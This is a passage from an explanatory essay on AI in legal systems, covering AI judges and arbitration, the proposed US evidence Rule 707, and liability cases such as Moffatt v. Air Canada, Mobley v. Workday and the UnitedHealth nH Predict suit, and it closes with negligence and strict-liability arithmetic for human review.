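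Judges in most legal systems are supposed to follow the law rather than their sympathies, so GPT-4o did better on this measure. It dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Chatbots may soon rarely invent cases, which would weaken any objection to AI judges based only on that problem.

One reply is that judging requires more than consistency with precedent. Courts sometimes need to notice that an old rule produces an unjust result in a new situation, and sympathy may prompt a judge to reconsider it. But sympathy can also be favouritism, and a single fictional appeal can't show which it was. A stronger reply is that skill at judging does not confer authority. Nobody appointed the model as a judge, no procedure exists for removing it if it decides badly, and its developer could change how it decides thousands of cases with one update.

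Arbitration partly avoids this objection, because arbitrators take their authority from the parties' agreement. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft award before issuing it. Two building firms disputing an unpaid invoice may reasonably prefer this to waiting a year for a decision.

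Consent has limits, though. French law lets only natural persons serve as arbitrators in domestic cases. A company could also put an AI arbitration clause in a contract that its customers never read. Consent cannot justify AI judges in ordinary courts, where a tenant may have no other way to recover the money and a defendant like Payalef does not choose to attend.

Speed is a serious argument for AI even in those courts. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales expected AI to enter every aspect of judges' work and to deliver justice faster and at more proportionate cost. Giammalva Bonfigli cites Prometea, a system that Buenos Aires prosecutors have used since 2017 to suggest outcomes in repetitive cases, such as claims for health care. In tests it helped staff finish 1,000 files in 45 days instead of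 174, and its suggestions had a 96% success rate after human review. However, Prometea's suggestions come from a fixed list of outcomes, so its users can count its mistakes, which is much harder to do with a chatbot that writes a new argument each time.

The hardest objection for courts to answer is that many judges already sign what other people write. Clerks at the US Supreme Court draft opinions, and so do court staff across Latin America. Giammalva Bonfigli argues that if this practice does not violate the right to a natural judge, an AI draft does not violate it merely because the judge did not write it.

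He considers several differences between clerks and software. A clerk is an identifiable official who owes a duty of confidentiality and can be disciplined, while the company behind a chatbot usually owes the court no such duty. A clerk has also read the file. Judges are supposed to supervise clerks, although an overworked judge may sign a clerk's draft unread too. None of these differences is decisive for him, but together they provide an imperfect way to check whether the judge was in control, which private use of a chatbot lacks.

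Others object that a clerk understands the case, whereas a language model only produces plausible text. Giammalva Bonfigli replies that the law requires the judge who signs a judgment to take responsibility for its reasoning and be able to defend it, but does not require whoever drafts it to understand it. This seems right as far as the law goes, but the problem then becomes how well the judge reads the draft.

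The Mississippi case shows that relying on a clerk is no longer clearly distinct from relying on software. Wingate's clerk was a human drafter with all the usual duties, but the clerk's use of AI introduced the fabrications. A judge who reads a clerk's draft now has to ask how the clerk produced it, which is one reason for the English guidance to cover clerks and assistants as well as judges.

Giammalva Bonfigli proposes that courts record the AI tool used, the questions and the answers. Judges would verify the content, declare that they had reviewed it and adopted it as their own reasoning, and tell the parties that they had used AI. They would also remove personal data before consulting an outside system. The declaration would establish who is responsible if a judge had not read the content, though Giammalva Bonfigli accepts that it would not prove the judge had read it.

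Chubut's highest court has in effect answered this proposal by saying that judges need not account for the materials behind their decisions. Judges have good reason to protect their deliberations, because a losing party would search a judge's notes for signs of doubt. A log of a judge's questions to a chatbot could reveal almost as much as those notes.

A narrower log might satisfy both sides. It would include the documents given to the tool and the summary or draft it produced, but not the judge's notes or private questions. In the tenant's claim, it would contain the January letter and the summary with the March date. An appeal court could see how the error got into the order without asking what the judge was thinking.

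## Courts as the place where someone must answer for an AI decision

The tenant could use a log like this to have the order corrected on appeal. People who sue for damages over an AI decision also need records. The court hearing their case is a forum in Bovens's full sense, because it can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and order someone to pay. But it acts only after the harm, and only if somebody sues. The claimant then has to prove what the system did, identify who must answer for it, and meet the legal standard for liability.

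### Machine output without an expert

Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party that calls an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. An expert who relies on an AI tool therefore has to defend the tool's reliability.

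A party can sometimes present a tool's output without an expert. Suppose a landlord in a federal case uses a program that examines photographs of a flat and attributes the damp to the tenant never opening a window. The landlord's assistant, who uploaded the photographs, testifies to what appeared on the screen but does not know how the program works. The court has then heard an expert opinion without hearing from an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

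Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) gives the text that the committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, published for comment. The rule would apply when "machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness" and Rule 702 would cover the same statement from a witness. The court could then admit the evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702". A second sentence exempts "simple scientific instruments", and the law firm Proskauer gives thermometers and scales as examples.

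The landlord would have to show, among other things, that the program worked on flats like this one. Under the committee's draft note, courts should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain. The party offering the output could still get it admitted by showing how the developers trained the system and that it made few errors in validation studies. This exception is sensible, since people rely on many things they cannot explain. But a low error rate would not help the tenant find out why the program was wrong about this flat.

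### Objections to Rule 707

Most people who commented on the rule thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the term covers a computer printout. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice, a national bar association, worried about the rule's effect on evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage.

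The committee considered the term "machine learning" in November 2025 but rejected it, partly because its meaning keeps changing. In May 2026 it settled on "artificial intelligence" (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new draft borrows a definition from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. On its own, that definition might include the fixed arithmetic of Australia's Robodebt scheme, but the draft note also points judges to a passage in the statute about systems that build models through automated analysis, which suggests a narrower reading. A narrow definition could leave out unreliable systems such as Robodebt, which used no AI.

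Others called the rule premature. The US Department of Justice, which cast the only vote against publishing it, thought Rule 702 already covered AI-generated evidence and that the need for a new rule was speculative. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Delay could harm defendants most, because they may face a facial recognition match presented by a witness who only "pressed the button", in Furman's phrase.

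Some also worried that, by setting out how machine output could be admitted without an expert, the rule might encourage parties to leave the expert out, which was the practice it was meant to restrain. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

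Roth is right about the present law, but a rule that describes an option can still lead more people to use it. The redraft addresses this by ordinarily requiring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in "exceptional circumstances." The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

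This strengthens another objection. Some commentators expected the rule to favour litigants with unlimited resources, because experts are expensive. A tenant with a free program that detects damp would struggle to pay an expert to defend it, while a large landlord could hire one expert to support its own program and another to attack the tenant's.

An expert who helps to get the output admitted also need not appear before the jury. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice therefore asks whether anyone can properly test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Lawyers can at least ask a human expert about shortcuts. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports on an expert who used ChatGPT to help create his report in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit. The draft note acknowledges the problem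 and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it. Research on automation bias gives little reason to expect such a warning to have much effect.

### A rule that keeps waiting

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for public comment. The comment period ran from August 2025 to 16 February 2026, and the committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). On 7 May 2026 it rewrote the rule but decided not to publish the new version yet. The Standing Committee, which supervises all the federal rules committees, took no action in June and left the matter for further study.

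The committee met again in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images that look real. Bellin's abstract, posted the same day as the meeting, says the proposed rule did not survive public comment. The published text did not, but the committee had kept working on its replacement. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

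The project may revive, but Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Ontario may move faster. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected the text of its draft rules in November.

### What records of human review can prove

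Under the draft note to Rule 707, a judge would look at what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. These questions matter in any case about an AI decision, whichever evidence rule applies. If the company has replaced the model since the decision, running the same file again may give a different answer, and the old log may be the only evidence of what happened.

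Records of human review are better at proving that nobody reviewed a case than that somebody did. A log can show that a credit officer never opened the payslips, but if the officer had them open for four minutes, it cannot show whether the officer read them. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. No one can study a medical file in that time, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors did not review the files.

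Logs create a risk for the organisation that keeps them, so it may be tempted to record only the final click, which shows little more than that a person approved the decision.

A record can also be false. Under Rule 901, a party need only offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that an item is what the party claims it is. The committee has a working draft of a stricter Rule 901(c) for suspected AI fabrications. The challenger would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. According to Brinsa, the committee's reporter has suggested signs that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held the file. Most of these signs could justify challenging a review log as well as a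 video, for example if the log shows forty careful reviews all ending in the same second.

The committee has held this draft back because few courts have encountered the problem. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and only 15 of the 931 who replied reported a deepfake challenge. However, that count excludes any fakes that nobody questioned. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which prosecutors had obtained an indictment using fabricated recordings from an informant. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case shows that fabricated evidence can lead to an indictment before anyone tests it.

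### Air Canada's chatbot

Proof of what a system did is of little use if every organisation involved blames another. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could book at the full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He kept a screenshot of the answer and bought tickets to attend his grandmother's funeral, but the airline refused his application because its actual policy did not allow refunds after travel.

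In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada also argued that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

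The case is a small claim and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to reject because Air Canada had chosen to use software to answer its customers. The dispute was also unusually easy to decide, because it involved only one company and a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which contradicted a written policy. If the chatbot had instead wrongly judged whether Moffatt's relationship to the deceased qualified, he would have had more trouble proving the error.

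### Workday and the employer's agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

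Workday replied that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. But US discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, in the older legal sense of those who act on someone else's behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on this theory. She reasoned that, if Mobley's allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, and that it made no difference that software did the work. A company that only supplied a spreadsheet would not be an agent, because the employer would still do the sorting.

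Under the reasoning in *Mobley v. Workday*, an employer that delegates hiring decisions to a vendor's software remains accountable for them, and the vendor becomes accountable too. Judge Rita Lin considered who had made the decisions in practice, rather than who had the formal power to make them, as the EU's Court of Justice did with the credit agency in *SCHUFA*. Vendors that want to avoid this accountability have a reason to give recruiters real control, but also a reason to describe their products as mere advice, however recruiters use them.

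In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Neither ruling found that the tools discriminated, and Workday denies that they did. To prove the claim, Mobley would have to separate the effect of Workday's recommendations from the choices of many employers, which is a large-scale case of Bovens's problem of many hands.

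### UnitedHealth and the promised physician

The families of two deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients needed care after leaving hospital, and stopped paying when the estimated time ended, even if the patients' doctors disagreed. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care and that company staff make coverage decisions under official criteria.

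In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurance documents described decisions by clinical staff and physicians, so the insurer might have broken its promise if software had decided instead.

Patients in this position need to show only that the insurer promised them a human decision, not that they had a general right to one. The claim depends on what the physicians did, so records of their review are central evidence. An insurer could respond by removing the promise from its next contract, though it might find the change awkward to explain to customers.

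The families also allege that patients won more than 90% of the appeals they brought, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. On those figures, if 10,000 patients received denials, 20 would appeal, at least 18 would win, and the other 9,980 denials would go unchallenged. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate does not show that 90% of all denials were wrong. But some of the patients who did not appeal probably had good cases too.

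### When negligence law requires human review

Many other claims depend on whether an organisation took reasonable care. The US judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

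*B* < *P* × *L*.

This assumes the precaution prevents all the harm. Human review prevents only some of it, so the right-hand side should be *s* × *P* × *L*, where *s* is the share of the expected loss that review prevents.

Suppose an insurer's system wrongly refuses treatment in one case in 50, and each error costs the patient $10,000. The expected loss is $200 a case. If review costs $50 a case, it breaks even when it prevents 25% of that loss. The insurer owes its patients a review that prevents 40%, because it saves $80. A review that prevents only 20% saves $40, which is less than it costs.

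Taken literally, this would let the insurer defend itself by proving that its reviewers were bad at their job. The court should therefore also ask whether better review was available. The insurer might train its reviewers, give them the patient's file, or have them look only at the riskiest cases. Under the table's assumptions, the riskiest quarter of cases accounts for 60% of the expected loss, and reviewing only that quarter costs $12.50 per case, averaged over all cases.

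| Review | Cost per case | Loss prevented per case | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, 40% effective | $50 | $80 | $30 |
| All cases, 20% effective | $50 | $40 | −$10 |
| Riskiest quarter, 40% effective | $12.50 | $48 | $35.50 |
| Riskiest quarter, 20% effective | $12.50 | $24 | $11.50 |

Even the weaker reviewers are worth their cost on the riskiest cases, so the insurer could not use their poor record to justify having no review. It also could not rely entirely on what its competitors do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have heard forecast by radio, and Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

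Better software might be cheaper than any of these. A $300,000 repair to a system that handles 100,000 cases costs $3 a case, and is worthwhile if it prevents just 2% of the loss. A court that asked only what the reviewer should have noticed would miss this option and help create a "moral crumple zone", in which the reviewer takes the blame for the system's failure.

The formula is less precise than it looks. Few organisations have measured *s*, and they would also have to subtract the harm done when reviewers overturn correct answers. Judges and juries rarely calculate anything, and mostly ask what a reasonable person would have done. A month of pain is also hard to value fairly in money. Still, the formula shows what evidence a claimant should demand, starting with any test of how many errors the reviewers catch.

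Claimants must also prove causation, which usually means showing that careful review would more likely than not have prevented their own loss. If all errors are equally harmful and equally hard to spot, a review that catches 40% of them would probably have missed any particular one. An insurer could then neglect a precaution it owed to every patient and still defeat each patient's claim. A patient with an obvious error in the file could still win, because a reviewer would probably have caught it.

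The EU's AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people bring fault-based claims over AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's failure to meet a duty of care and what an AI system produced or failed to produce. A provider's failure to design a high-risk system for effective human oversight could have supported that presumption. Courts could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, which leaves these questions largely to national law.

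### Strict liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

With the figures above, a manufacturer liable for every loss would pay $200 a case without review. If it could arrange the 40% review, its total cost would fall to $170: $50 for review and $120 for the remaining losses. The 20% review would raise the total to $210, so the manufacturer would not arrange it. Strict liability gives the manufacturer the same reason to take worthwhile precautions as negligence does, but it changes who bears the remaining loss. When no review is worth its cost, negligence law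 leaves the whole $200 with the patients, while strict liability moves it to the manufacturer.

The manufacturer would not pay for every error, because an error does not prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The AI in the knee-scan study, for example, made fewer mistakes than clinicians working alone, so a patient harmed by one of its errors might struggle to show that the public was entitled to expect greater safety.

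The directive makes proof easier for claimants. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Companies that keep poor logs may therefore lose cases they could have won.

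A manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by blaming someone else's mistake. If a defective system misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the hospital. This protects patients from a dispute about whether the radiologist or the system should have caught the tumour.

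However, the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to private property or data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not qualify on their own. A patient whose health suffers because of a defective system may have a claim, but a rejected job applicant like Mobley would not. The tenant lost only money and would not have a claim either, so the tenant's best remedy is still an appeal with the January letter attached.
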